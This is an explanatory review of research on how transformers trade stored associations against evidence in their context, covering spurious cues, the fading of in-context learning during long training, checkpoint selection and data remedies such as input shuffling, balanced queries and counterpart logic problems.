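Every input has d coordinates, each either 1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁ · x₂, so it is 1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third coordinate, x₃, is a spurious cue that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

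Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is informative about the label, but the cue, x₃, has a correlation of 1 − 2λ with it. When training starts, the network's outputs are close to zero, and the gradient towards a single informative coordinate is much larger than the gradient towards a combination of two. The weights for the cue and for the XOR of x₁ and x₂ both grow by a constant factor per step, but an additional term makes the cue's weights larger early in training. The corresponding term for the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

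The cue then hinders learning of the XOR feature, much as stored associations hinder learning of an induction head, because the examples that the cue classifies correctly soon contribute little to the gradient. The theorem shows that accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

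The result requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare. If λ is constant, the cue need not win permanently. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR, using different neurons from those that had learned the cue, although the cue never disappeared entirely. For an idealised single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated that the XOR feature, once the cue has settled, grows at the rate

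R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln[(1 − λ)/λ].

This is 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.091 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. Learning is therefore more than four times slower with 1% exceptions than with 10%, and about 29 times slower with 0.1%.

The theorem does not directly apply to context use, because the network has no attention and both features are part of a single fixed-length input.

### When the cue does not win

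The same kind of competition can favor the intended rule. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies data in which some features cause the outcome and others are its effects. A model meant to predict the outcome from its causes can instead use the effects, which may become unreliable under new conditions.

In a simplified transformer, strongly correlated causes can prevent the model from learning the spurious effects. The weights for the dominant cause grow quickly while the other weights stay small. Attention then shifts towards the causes, and the trained model relies almost entirely on them. Zhang and colleagues call this correlation crowding-out. They proved that it occurs under a condition on the strength of the correlations, and observed the same process in experiments with images and text.

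A model therefore does not necessarily rely on a spurious cue when one is available. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, the cue had an early advantage because the intended rule required combining two coordinates, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' data, a strong causal feature has the advantage. However, ordinary training is guaranteed to find the causal features only when their correlations are strong enough.

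The network's design also affects which features are easy to learn. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network applies between layers, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers trained MLPs on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. With ReLU, the networks used only the digit. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

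Optimising the activation functions for either part of the image made the networks rely more on that part. The researchers did this with validation images in which only the desired part predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which feature the network should use. The effect also weakened with time, and after long training the networks again relied mainly on the simpler feature.

In a follow-up paper, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced two standard nonlinear functions, the activation function and the softmax that turns attention scores into shares, with curves optimised for a particular task. Two of the tasks require the context: repeating a sequence, and finding an earlier marker and returning the item after it. The modified transformers generally learned their tasks faster and more reliably.

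On the copying task, standard transformers trained on sequences of up to ten tokens failed completely on longer ones. Changing how positions were encoded improved performance on longer sequences, and an optimised activation function improved it further but did not solve the problem. Most of the benefits were specific to one task, and many of the modified transformers did worse than the standard one on other tasks. The results show that design affects how easily a transformer learns to use its context. They do not show that a better design would make it ignore a shortcut, because none of the tasks included a competing cue.

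### Simplicity preferences within the context

None of these experiments pitted a stored association against evidence in a transformer's context while varying the complexity of each. It is reasonable to infer from them that a simple stored cue can displace a more complex context rule, but they didn't show this directly. Kawata and colleagues proved that a transformer that reads its context can settle on a shortcut, but in their task the variety of gaps and triggers determined whether it did.

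A related question is whether transformers prefer simple explanations of the context itself. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training transformers on two kinds of symbol sequences. The next symbol depended only on the current one in some sequences, and on the last three in the others. The probabilities were new in every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the context.

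With three possible symbols, the simple kind of sequence has six free probabilities and the complex kind has 54. The complex kind can reproduce any simple sequence exactly by ignoring the two older symbols, so both explanations fit a simple sequence. After enough training, the transformers used counts of neighbouring pairs for simple sequences and used counts based on the last three symbols only for complex ones.

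Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. They compare explanations by the probability of the context under each one, averaged over all possible values of the unknown probabilities. A complex explanation spreads its probability over many more sequences, so each sequence gets less.

In a small example, a sequence of 0s and 1s contains 20 symbols that follow a 0 and 20 that follow a 1. The simple explanation has one unknown probability of a 1, and the complex explanation has separate probabilities after a 0 and after a 1. The two explanations are equally likely beforehand, as are all values of each probability. If ten symbols in each group are 1s, both explanations can fit the data equally well, but the simple one is 2.7 times as likely. If 15 of the symbols after a 0 are 1s and only 5 of those after a 1 are, the complex explanation is about 53 times as likely, so fairly modest evidence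 is enough to outweigh the preference for simplicity.

This preference need not come from the architecture, because the training data contained both kinds of sequence and the best possible predictor for that mixture would have the same preference. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) shows more generally that the next-token loss, summed over a sequence, equals the length of a code in which each token is predicted from those before it. Marty and colleagues used the same kind of code to measure the description length of a rule. Minimising this loss favours models that make few errors and need few examples to work out the pattern in their context.

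Pretrained models show similar preferences. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule, which is the less sensitive one. This is a single test of a model that is now old. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that, for a fixed context, a larger forecasting model gave the simpler continuation a higher probability more consistently than smaller ones did.

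This kind of preference can produce a shortcut in a model that relies fully on its context. In Tang and colleagues' film review experiment, the meaningless trigger word explained the labels in the prompt more simply than the sentiment of the reviews did, and it fitted every example. More varied examples may help. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-3 favored functions that increase with their input, but examples in the prompt could shift this preference. In the GPT-4 test, one example whose first bit differed from the majority of the other three would have ruled out copying.

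## How long to train, and why context use can fade

In-context learning can develop and then disappear within a single training run, even while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this transience. A conflict test on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) only measures how the model behaves at that point in training, so the result may not hold earlier or later in the run.

### What happened when the 2022 experiments ran longer

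The 2022 experiments with handwritten characters stopped after about 500,000 training steps, before ICL had reached its peak. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps. Their standard model had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always use either its context or its memory.

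Accuracy on characters with temporary labels, which the model could learn only from the context, rose to a peak and then gradually declined. Over the same period, memory for the usual labels slowly improved. The decline was unexpected because the model could solve every training sequence from the context alone. In-context learning had also faded in some of the 2022 runs, but those runs included sequences that the model could solve only from memory.

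Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. More characters gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Training on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each worked better than training on 1,600 characters with 160 each, although both sets had 256,000 drawings in total. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the decline of ICL, but with an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared.

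L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, had the strongest effect. At moderate strength it stopped ICL from declining for as long as the runs lasted, and memorisation faded instead. Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than memorisation does. If the penalty was too strong, ICL became transient again. ICL also still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers, but lasted better when it applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. This fits other evidence that models store associations largely in feed-forward layers.

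The models were small, none was a language model, and each setting had two runs. Replacing the drawings with token vectors from LLaMA language models produced the same rise and decline, but the task was still to match items with labels.

### A late strategy that shares parts with ICL

The two-layer network in "Strategy Coopetition" also lost ICL, but it ended up with the hybrid described earlier, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network recalls a character's usual label and can output it only if the context contains that label.

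ICL and the hybrid use the same second-layer heads, which find a label in the context and copy it. During the ICL phase, the first-layer heads attend to the previous item, as in any induction head. Later, in the hybrid, they attend to the current item instead, and the second layer searches the context for the label that was paired with the query's character in training.

To confirm this, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints. A first layer from any checkpoint after the earliest part of training behaved much as it had originally, even when paired with the second layer from the end of the run. Holding the first layer fixed at a given checkpoint largely stopped further change in behaviour.

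The shared second layer also helps ICL develop. When labels changed at random between sequences, so that only ICL could work, a new network made little progress for a long time, but one that started with the second layer from the end of an ordinary run learned quickly.

That second layer could have retained something from the earlier ICL phase, so the researchers also trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid could solve. Its second layer helped ICL if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later. When they continued training this network on ordinary data, ICL appeared and then faded if they started from an early checkpoint, and never appeared if they started from a later one. A partly formed hybrid can therefore help ICL, while a complete one prevents it. "Coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition.

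A simplified version of their mathematical model is

loss = (E_context + μ) · E_hybrid + competition.

E_context and E_hybrid measure how far each strategy is from complete, and the competition term penalises having both first-layer mechanisms at once. The constant μ is an error that remains even when ICL is fully developed. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid can reduce the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces ICL. If μ is zero, the model keeps the strategy that develops faster, which in this task is ICL.

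One possible source of μ is imperfect matching, because the context contains a different drawing of the query's character. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both the context and the query, ICL lasted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. The evidence from the 12-layer network is weaker, because ICL had not completely faded in its comparison run either.

### Different learning speeds

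One explanation for the order in which the strategies appear is that they develop at different speeds. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studied a one-layer transformer that labels a query item after seeing 100 labelled items, one of which is the same as the query. The full dataset had K items, each with one of two labels. The network memorised the labels and never learned to use the context when K was far below 10,000, but always learned to use the context when K was far above that.

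The network could have memorised larger datasets, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the change. Nguyen and Reddy's theory treats memorisation and ICL as separate circuits whose scores add up. The stored labels leave less error for ICL to correct, as in Musat and colleagues' gradient formula, so ICL has to develop before memorisation is nearly complete. The condition is

t_ICL < T_K,

where t_ICL is the time that ICL would need without competition and T_K measures how long memorisation leaves room for it. T_K grows roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items give ICL about five times as long. The time t_ICL is proportional to the number of items in the context. Together, these imply that the threshold for K grows as the context length to the power of about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41.

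Other studies disagree about how much a longer context delays ICL. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a different task and a modified transformer, and derives an emergence time that grows with the square of the context length. An estimate from one setup may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Random starting weights matter most near the threshold. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, most networks either learned in-context learning fairly early or did not learn it at all, so two runs with identical data can end with opposite strategies.

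In this theory, ICL fades only if regularisation weakens it. After ICL has developed, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ c · e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where w is the strength of the context's contribution, λ is the penalty on it, and c measures how much remains to be memorised. The best w satisfies w · e^w = c/λ. With λ = 0.001, it is about 5.2 when c is 1, 0.57 when c is 0.001, and 0.01 when c is 0.00001. As memorisation progresses, a strong contribution from the context is no longer worth its penalty.

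### Choosing the predictor with the lower error

The gating model of Bryan Chan and colleagues, in which α is the weight of the stored predictor g against the context predictor h, explains the change by accuracy instead. In the idealised version, the gate for an input x is

α(x) = 1 if E[loss of g on x] ≤ E[loss of h on x], and 0 otherwise.

E is the average over possible correct answers, and x includes the context. A real model has no access to these expected losses, but Chan and colleagues show that an idealised training procedure can learn nearly the same choice from observed losses.

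The predictor stored in the weights improves on an item each time that item appears in training. The context predictor's error can't fall below a certain level if the context also contains irrelevant labels and attention can't exclude them completely. The model therefore switches from using context to using its weights first for frequent items.

The table shows this for eight labelled items in the context and ten possible labels, using the limit on attention from Chan and colleagues' example. The calculation assumes that each item always has the same label and that memory gives this label a probability of (n + 0.5)/(n + 5) after n examples, a standard estimate.

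| Irrelevant labels in the context | Lowest possible loss from the context | Examples before memory is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.03 | 160 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.49 | 7 |

A real transformer may sharpen its attention during training, which would lower its loss when it uses the context and delay the switch. It also generalises between similar items, while the model's memory stores each item separately.

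Experiments with two-layer transformers followed the predicted pattern. Five common classes made up 90% of the data, and five rare ones made up the rest. With larger training sets, ICL disappeared first for the common classes, so for a time the transformer used memory for common items and the context for rare ones. ICL lasted longer with 95 rare classes instead of five. With noisier inputs, which are harder to memorise, ICL did not decline over the range tested.

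Chan and colleagues also tested Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, half with real names and cities and half with invented ones. It learned all the real pairs and half of the invented ones. They then put a different city in the prompt, for example stating that Kaitlyn lives in "Kjheergg" before asking where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city, and even when it did not, it assigned that city a higher probability than the original model did.

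This shows that memorising a few facts can weaken a language model's use of context. But the model had acquired ICL long before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning questions could be answered only from memory, so the result is not evidence that ICL fades during ordinary pretraining.

### Trading loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same changes as a trade-off between loss and complexity. One task uses D urns, each containing a different mixture of balls. Each training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the model has to predict the next ball.

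A memorising predictor works out which of the D training urns the balls probably came from and uses that urn's stored mixture. A generalising predictor estimates the mixture from the draws, without assuming the urn is familiar. Both use the context, but the memorising predictor is limited to mixtures from training. For example, suppose training included two urns, with 90% and 10% red balls, and a new sequence contains six red balls and four blue ones. The memorising predictor gives the next ball an 89% chance of being red, because the sequence fits the first urn much better than the second. A generalising predictor that treats all mixtures as equally likely beforehand gives 58%.

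Wurgaft and colleagues describe a transformer's output as an average of the two predictions. The weight of the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). In the notation used here,

η = γ · t^(1 − s) · ΔL − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β).

- t is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising one, measured on the training tasks.
- C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data that each one needs.
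- γ, s and β are constants fitted to the transformer's behaviour. They determine how fast evidence accumulates and how strongly complexity counts.

A positive η favours memorisation. Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the simpler, general rule prevails. The loss term grows with t, so the memorising predictor eventually takes over if it fits the training data better. The switch comes when η is zero:

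t* = [ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1 − s)).

Adding urns increases the complexity of memorising them and usually reduces the loss advantage of memorising. If s were 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving ΔL would make t* 16 times as large.

With only three fitted constants, the formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions in the urn task, linear regression and classification. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The comparison covered only sequences from the training tasks, so it did not test predictions on new tasks.

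Here, unlike in Marty and colleagues' description-length account, training longer on the same finite set of tasks can favour memorisation, although the model learns nothing new about the wider range of possible tasks.

### Number and variety of training tasks

In these experiments, a task is a rule that generates a sequence, such as an urn's mixture. A model can easily store a few tasks, but storing many is harder and brings less benefit. Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that the number of pretraining tasks affects whether transformers can solve new linear regression tasks from the same distribution (recounted in Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*).

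Goddard and colleagues varied both the number of tasks and how similar they were. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training directions all lay within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was less than about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from the range they had seen. At larger angles, they did about equally well in every direction. Noise in the examples raised the transition to about 135°.

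These angles cover nearly all possible directions. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a given one, and more than 99% lie within 135°. Models trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, give stronger evidence of generalisation because they already did better on distant tasks than a predictor that always chose the closest task in the training range.

The researchers also trained 480 models to compare the two kinds of variety. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks within the training range but not outside it. Models could solve tasks from the whole space only when their training tasks were both numerous and varied. A model trained on many similar tasks can therefore score well on new items and still be unable to use an unfamiliar context.

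However, when the context contained few examples, models trained on a narrow range of tasks were more accurate on that range than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for linear regression. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) find that including more extreme tasks in training helps a model identify the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise less well if training data are limited.

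The number of tasks also affects whether longer training helps. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss fell steadily regardless of the number of tasks. The loss on new tasks rose during training when there were few tasks, but fell throughout when there were many.

### Testing the explanations against each other

The three explanations are partly compatible, because a strategy can be simpler, develop faster and still have a higher final loss. They differ in what should happen when an experiment changes only one of these properties. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) changed only how fast a strategy develops. They trained transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which one of K fixed tables gave the probabilities of the next symbol based on the current one. A network could estimate these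 probabilities from the context, or identify the table and use the values it had stored for it.

The outcome depended on K:

- Below about 94 tables, the network memorised them without first learning the full general rule.
- Between about 94 and 7,000, it learned the general rule first and later switched to memorisation, given enough training.
- Above about 7,000, it should keep the general rule indefinitely. This threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite run can rule out a later switch.

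To test how much learning speed matters at the lower threshold, the researchers made the network learn the general rule more slowly by scaling down part of its gradient. The threshold roughly doubled, even though this did not change what the network could compute or how well either strategy fitted the data. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving the network the table's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Loss and complexity alone therefore can't determine which strategy comes first. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could perhaps fit the change in the threshold with different constants, but it would not have predicted the change from the two strategies alone.

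The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a table's identity into predictions reduced the threshold tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues instead suggest that ICL can last with many tasks because the switch to memorisation takes much longer. They saw models move slowly towards memorisation even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues claim that such models only move closer to the general rule. It would take very long runs to distinguish a permanent limit from an extremely late switch.

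Speed does not fully explain why ICL fades. Nguyen and Reddy's theory requires regularisation of the attention circuit, but the 2023 experiments found that ICL faded without any. The gating model explains this better if memory ends up with a slightly lower loss than copying. The test with identical drawings supports that explanation, since ICL lasted when matching became easier. The test is not conclusive, because identical drawings may also have made ICL develop faster. Chan and colleagues leave open what happens when both strategies can perform equally well.

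The speed theory and the gating model both treat the two strategies as separate, so neither explains why a partly formed hybrid helps ICL. In networks with shared circuits, the order in which the parts develop also matters.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) gives a newer account, in which the strategies don't compete. In this account, a model moves towards the memorising solution throughout training, but first learns a simplified version of it that happens to be close to the general rule. ICL then fades because further training adds the details of the training tasks. The paper reports that transformers learn the same kind of simplified solution. This could explain why the general rule appears at all, but Gibson and colleagues found different circuits for the two strategies in their task, so the change there involved more than added detail.

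### Which strategy comes first

In Musat and colleagues' theorem, the model stores associations first, which delays the induction head. In the experiments on transience, the model starts by using context, and stored labels matter later. The order may differ because of how hard it is to memorise in each case.

In Musat and colleagues' model, all the common pairs push the weights in the same direction, and there were only 16 common tokens. The network in "Strategy Coopetition" had to learn labels for 12,800 characters, each with 20 drawings. The hybrid began to work alongside ICL after about 3 million sequences, when each character had been the query only about 230 times on average.

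It is therefore plausible that one easily found map forms before an induction head, while thousands of separate associations take longer. This is an inference, since neither study varied only how difficult memorising was. The best support comes from Gibson and colleagues, whose network memorised first when there were few tables and learned the general rule first when there were more. Making memorisation easier extended the range in which memorisation came first.

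Other differences may matter too. Musat and colleagues' main training run included many rare tokens that the model could solve only by using the context, whereas in the experiments on transience it could in principle solve every sequence from memory. The late strategy in "Strategy Coopetition" still needed the context and shared a layer with ICL. A direct test would vary the number of separate associations in one network without changing how often memory gives the right answer.

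### Choosing a checkpoint

The lowest training loss is a poor guide to the best checkpoint for a model that has to use its context. A better method is to save checkpoints throughout the run and score each on the new-item, weights-only and conflict sets. Because the rise and decline in context use can be far apart, it makes sense to space the checkpoints by a constant factor, such as saving one each time the number of steps doubles. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of the transience experiments.

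| Training steps | Training loss | New items | Weights only | Conflicts won by the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.40 | 61% | 4% | 70% |
| 4 million | 0.05 | 96% | 18% | 94% |
| 16 million | 0.02 | 84% | 35% | 41% |
| 64 million | 0.01 | 53% | 52% | 3% |

Someone choosing by loss would pick the last checkpoint, although that model has almost stopped using its context. The second checkpoint is best for a model that should follow its input. If the model also has to answer from memory, a checkpoint between the second and third may be a better compromise.

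The conflict score can show a decline in context use earlier than the new-item score. In "Strategy Coopetition", ICL and the hybrid coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million sequences. For part of that time, the network could still use new labels, but it increasingly gave the stored label when the context showed a different one.

Stopping too early is also a risk. ICL often appears suddenly after a long period with little progress, so a model with a low score may still learn it. Near a threshold, a failed run is worth repeating with different starting weights before concluding that the data is the cause. The 2022 experiments also showed that a high score at the end of a run doesn't mean ICL will last.

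Earlier checkpoints are worth keeping even after the loss has improved, because more training may not restore in-context learning (ICL). In the test that began with hybrid-only data, later checkpoints did not develop ICL even when the new training data allowed it. Choosing the final checkpoint also requires new test items, because the best score among many checkpoints will be partly due to chance.

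None of these studies shows ICL fading during the pretraining of a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and Zipfian distribution of language might delay the decline, but warned that developers who train small models for an unusually long time might eventually encounter it. It therefore makes sense to test a language model's context use throughout training rather than assume that a longer run has damaged it.

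## Training a model from scratch to use its context

Choosing a good checkpoint only helps if the model learned to use its context at some point during training. If it never did, or if it also has to keep its stored knowledge, the developer has to change the training. Varying the gaps between tokens can prevent positional shortcuts, and moderate regularisation can preserve in-context learning for longer. The remedies below instead act on the stored association or on the cue. They differ in how much the developer has to know about the cue and how much stored knowledge the model loses.

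### Making the stored mapping useless

If the same rule links inputs to answers in every training sequence, a model can learn the rule once and ignore the examples in its context. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues showed this in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that a model must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so the background is a cue. In the test pictures, the background does not predict the type of bird.

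A pretrained image model turned each picture into 768 numbers. The researchers then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of labelled pictures. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. With 512 labelled examples in the context, the transformer did essentially no better than with two.

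The remedy was to shuffle the 768 numbers, using the same new order for every picture in a sequence but a different order for each sequence. If the weights store the rule that a large first number means "waterbird", the rule fails in the next sequence, where that number might be in position 500. Comparing the query with the labelled examples still works, because shuffling the numbers of two pictures in the same way doesn't change the distance between them.

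With shuffling, the model used its context. The 2022 experiments with handwritten characters used the same principle but changed the labels between sequences, whereas this method changes the inputs.

The number of possible orders affects how much the model can memorise. Harutyunyan and colleagues first tried 10,000 stored rotations of the inputs. Applied to 4,795 pictures, these give about 48 million different inputs, which the model could still memorise to some extent. Random shuffles take little compute to generate and almost never repeat.

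After training with shuffling, the model took the meaning of the labels mostly from its context, but its weights still held some information specific to the task. When the researchers trained the model with shuffling and a further remedy described below, then swapped the two labels at test time, overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points and worst-group accuracy by about five.

The method suits inputs that are plain lists of numbers. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to give words new meanings in every document, but that would also prevent the model from learning the language.

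### Breaking the link between the cue and the answer

A model that reads its context can still learn the wrong rule from it. With shuffling alone, accuracy on Waterbirds was about five points higher on the common combinations of bird and background than on the combination with the lowest accuracy. The examples in the context have the same bias as the training set, so classifying by background fits them almost as well as classifying by bird.

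Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore changed which pictures the model had to label. In the context, 90% of the birds in each class had the usual background. The queries came equally from all four combinations of bird class and background, so a model that followed the background would be right only half the time. This makes training resemble the test, which also pairs biased examples with an unbiased query.

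Balancing only the last picture in each sequence is not enough. Transformers normally learn from a prediction at every position, so training would still reward the model for using the background in its earlier predictions. Training on only the last prediction would solve this, but it would be slower because the model would learn from just one prediction per long sequence.

The solution was to insert a separate query after every labelled example:

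picture 1, label 1, query 1, picture 2, label 2, query 2, …

Each query can attend to the labelled examples before it, but no other token can attend to the query. The position numbers also skip the queries, so the model processes the rest of the sequence as if the queries were absent. A single pass over a sequence with 512 examples therefore produces 512 balanced predictions, each with a different amount of context.

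This added little to shuffling on the original pictures, because the image model represented birds much more clearly than backgrounds. A simple classifier trained on 512 pictures could identify the type of bird about 95% of the time and the background only about 65%. The researchers made a harder dataset by adding a fixed vector, as long as an average picture vector, to every picture with one background and subtracting it from every picture with the other. This made the background perfectly identifiable.

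On this harder dataset, the balanced queries made a large difference, but only with shuffling. Without shuffling, the model memorised the training pictures. Once it had fitted all of them, changing how often each combination appeared had little effect on what it learned. The combined method also had higher worst-group accuracy at every context length than three conventional methods, including one designed to minimise worst-group error.

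Training protected the model only against the cue in its training data. A model trained on the original pictures and tested on the harder dataset got every common combination right and every uncommon one wrong, as if it had followed the background. When it had to label the background, with the bird as the misleading feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. On new tasks without a misleading feature, it classified pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples.

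Training on many tasks with different cues helped. The researchers took pairs from 191 categories of animals and plants and created a new cue for each sequence by copying some of the numbers from one category into a minority of pictures from the other. Given at least 32 examples, the model handled new cues of this kind about as well as the conventional methods or better. It also did well on the original Waterbirds, which it had never trained on, but failed completely on the harder dataset. When the researchers varied the length of the added vector, performance held up until the vector was about 40% as long as an average picture vector.

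These experiments also tested replacing one query in four with a picture that had already appeared in the context, to encourage induction heads. The model could then find the picture and copy its label. With this change, training left its initial plateau after about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000, and final accuracy improved slightly.

Balanced queries require labelling the cue in every training picture, which is usually expensive. Artificial cues avoid this cost because the developer knows where they are. A training run took 12 to 18 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

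### Adding near-identical examples with the opposite answer

Balanced queries reuse existing examples, but a developer can also construct uncommon combinations that are missing or too rare. Vompa and Tammet (2026) did this for logic problems in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Each problem lists facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a given statement follows from them. For example, D follows in two steps from the facts A and B and the rules "A and B imply C" and "C implies D".

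The context contains everything needed for the answer, but the model can also guess from features that are easy to count. For example, in randomly generated problems, a statement is more likely to be provable if the problem has many rules or if the statement appears often.

The remedy adds a counterpart for each problem, with nearly the same counts but the opposite answer. To make D unprovable, one could replace "C implies D" with "E implies D", where E cannot be derived. This keeps the number of rules and the number of times D appears the same. To make an unprovable statement provable, the remedy adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

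Ideally, each problem's counterpart keeps the cue but reverses the answer. If the cue gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 problems, it is then right for only 100 of their counterparts. That makes it right for 1,000 of the 2,000 problems, which is no better than guessing.

The real counterparts came close to this for some features. The table shows the correlation between each feature and whether the statement is provable.

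| Feature | Original problems | Counterparts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the statement appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the statement | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

Vompa and Tammet explain with a linear classifier why counterparts discourage shortcuts. Let Δφ be the difference in countable features between a problem and its counterpart, w the classifier's weights, and ε the difference in score needed to separate the two. Then

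‖w‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖.

If the features differ by 0.01 instead of 1, the weights must be 100 times as large, and an L2 penalty on them is 10,000 times as large. Regularisation therefore discourages the shortcut. This does not prove that a transformer will learn the intended rule, because a transformer is not a linear classifier.

The table shows a possible loophole. A statement is more likely to be provable with more rules in the original problems, but less likely in the counterparts. A model that could recognise counterparts could therefore still use the number of rules as a cue, reversing its prediction for the counterparts. The networks in the digit experiment of Marty and colleagues similarly combined color with a watermark.

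To separate the effect of the counterparts from the effect of more data, Vompa and Tammet trained models on half of the original problems plus a counterpart for each. They tested these models on problems from a different generator, which gives the rules a more hierarchical structure. When the models answered without writing out the steps, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.1%, but this gain varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. On problems that needed longer proofs than those in training, accuracy rose more consistently, from 54.5% to 61.9%.

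Accuracy on new problems from the training generator with proofs of familiar length was 97.5% without counterparts and 97.8% with them, so a test on ordinary held-out data would have shown almost no benefit from them.

The counterparts also reduced accuracy on the training generator's problems, by an average of 27.5 points, in models that trained only on direct answers. When models also learned to write out proofs of the same problems, the average loss was only 0.5 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that some models depend so heavily on shortcuts that removing the shortcuts leaves nothing the models can easily learn from. This agrees with the path-star experiments, in which models mostly failed unless the training data broke the search into smaller parts.

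The method doubles the amount of training data. Generating the counterparts took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, roughly as long as the training. The method also requires a way to change the answer while keeping the cues nearly constant, and a reliable way to check the new answer. A logic solver can check answers here, but no similar tool exists for most text. The models were small and the problems artificial, so the size of the benefit for ordinary language is unknown.

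### Choosing a corpus that supports memory and context

Language models need stored knowledge, so training that removes every stable association would make them much less useful. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for training texts that teach a model to use both its stored knowledge and its context. They trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, a city of birth, a university and a subject of study.

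The tests closely match the three-set protocol. The new items are unfamiliar people, and the conflicts are false details about familiar people. In the new-item test, the context also included biographies of two other people. No test reused the exact wording of the training texts.

When each fact appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from its context. In a second version, each document contained two differently worded biographies of each of three people, in random order. The facts in a person's first biography can be predicted only from memory, but those in the second can be predicted from the first. The model learned to use its context first and to recall facts later.

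When the context conflicted with a stored answer, this model nearly always followed the context, even though it gave the correct stored answer a probability of about 0.998 when there was no context. Kim and colleagues regard this as excessive reliance on the context. But a system that has to answer from the documents it receives should behave this way, so clean repetition may be enough for such a system.

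The researchers then made the two biographies inconsistent by replacing some details in the first with random ones and leaving the second correct. When they replaced only 1% of the details, the model still relied mainly on the context early in training but later switched to memory.

A rough calculation shows why so few errors can matter. If a city of birth is one of 200 and the first biography gives the wrong city 1% of the time, a model that predicts the second mention only from the first cannot have an average loss below about 0.11. The trained model's memory gave the right answer a probability of about 0.997, which is a loss of 0.003. Memory this good predicts the second mention better than the first mention does, as in the gating model of Bryan Chan and colleagues.

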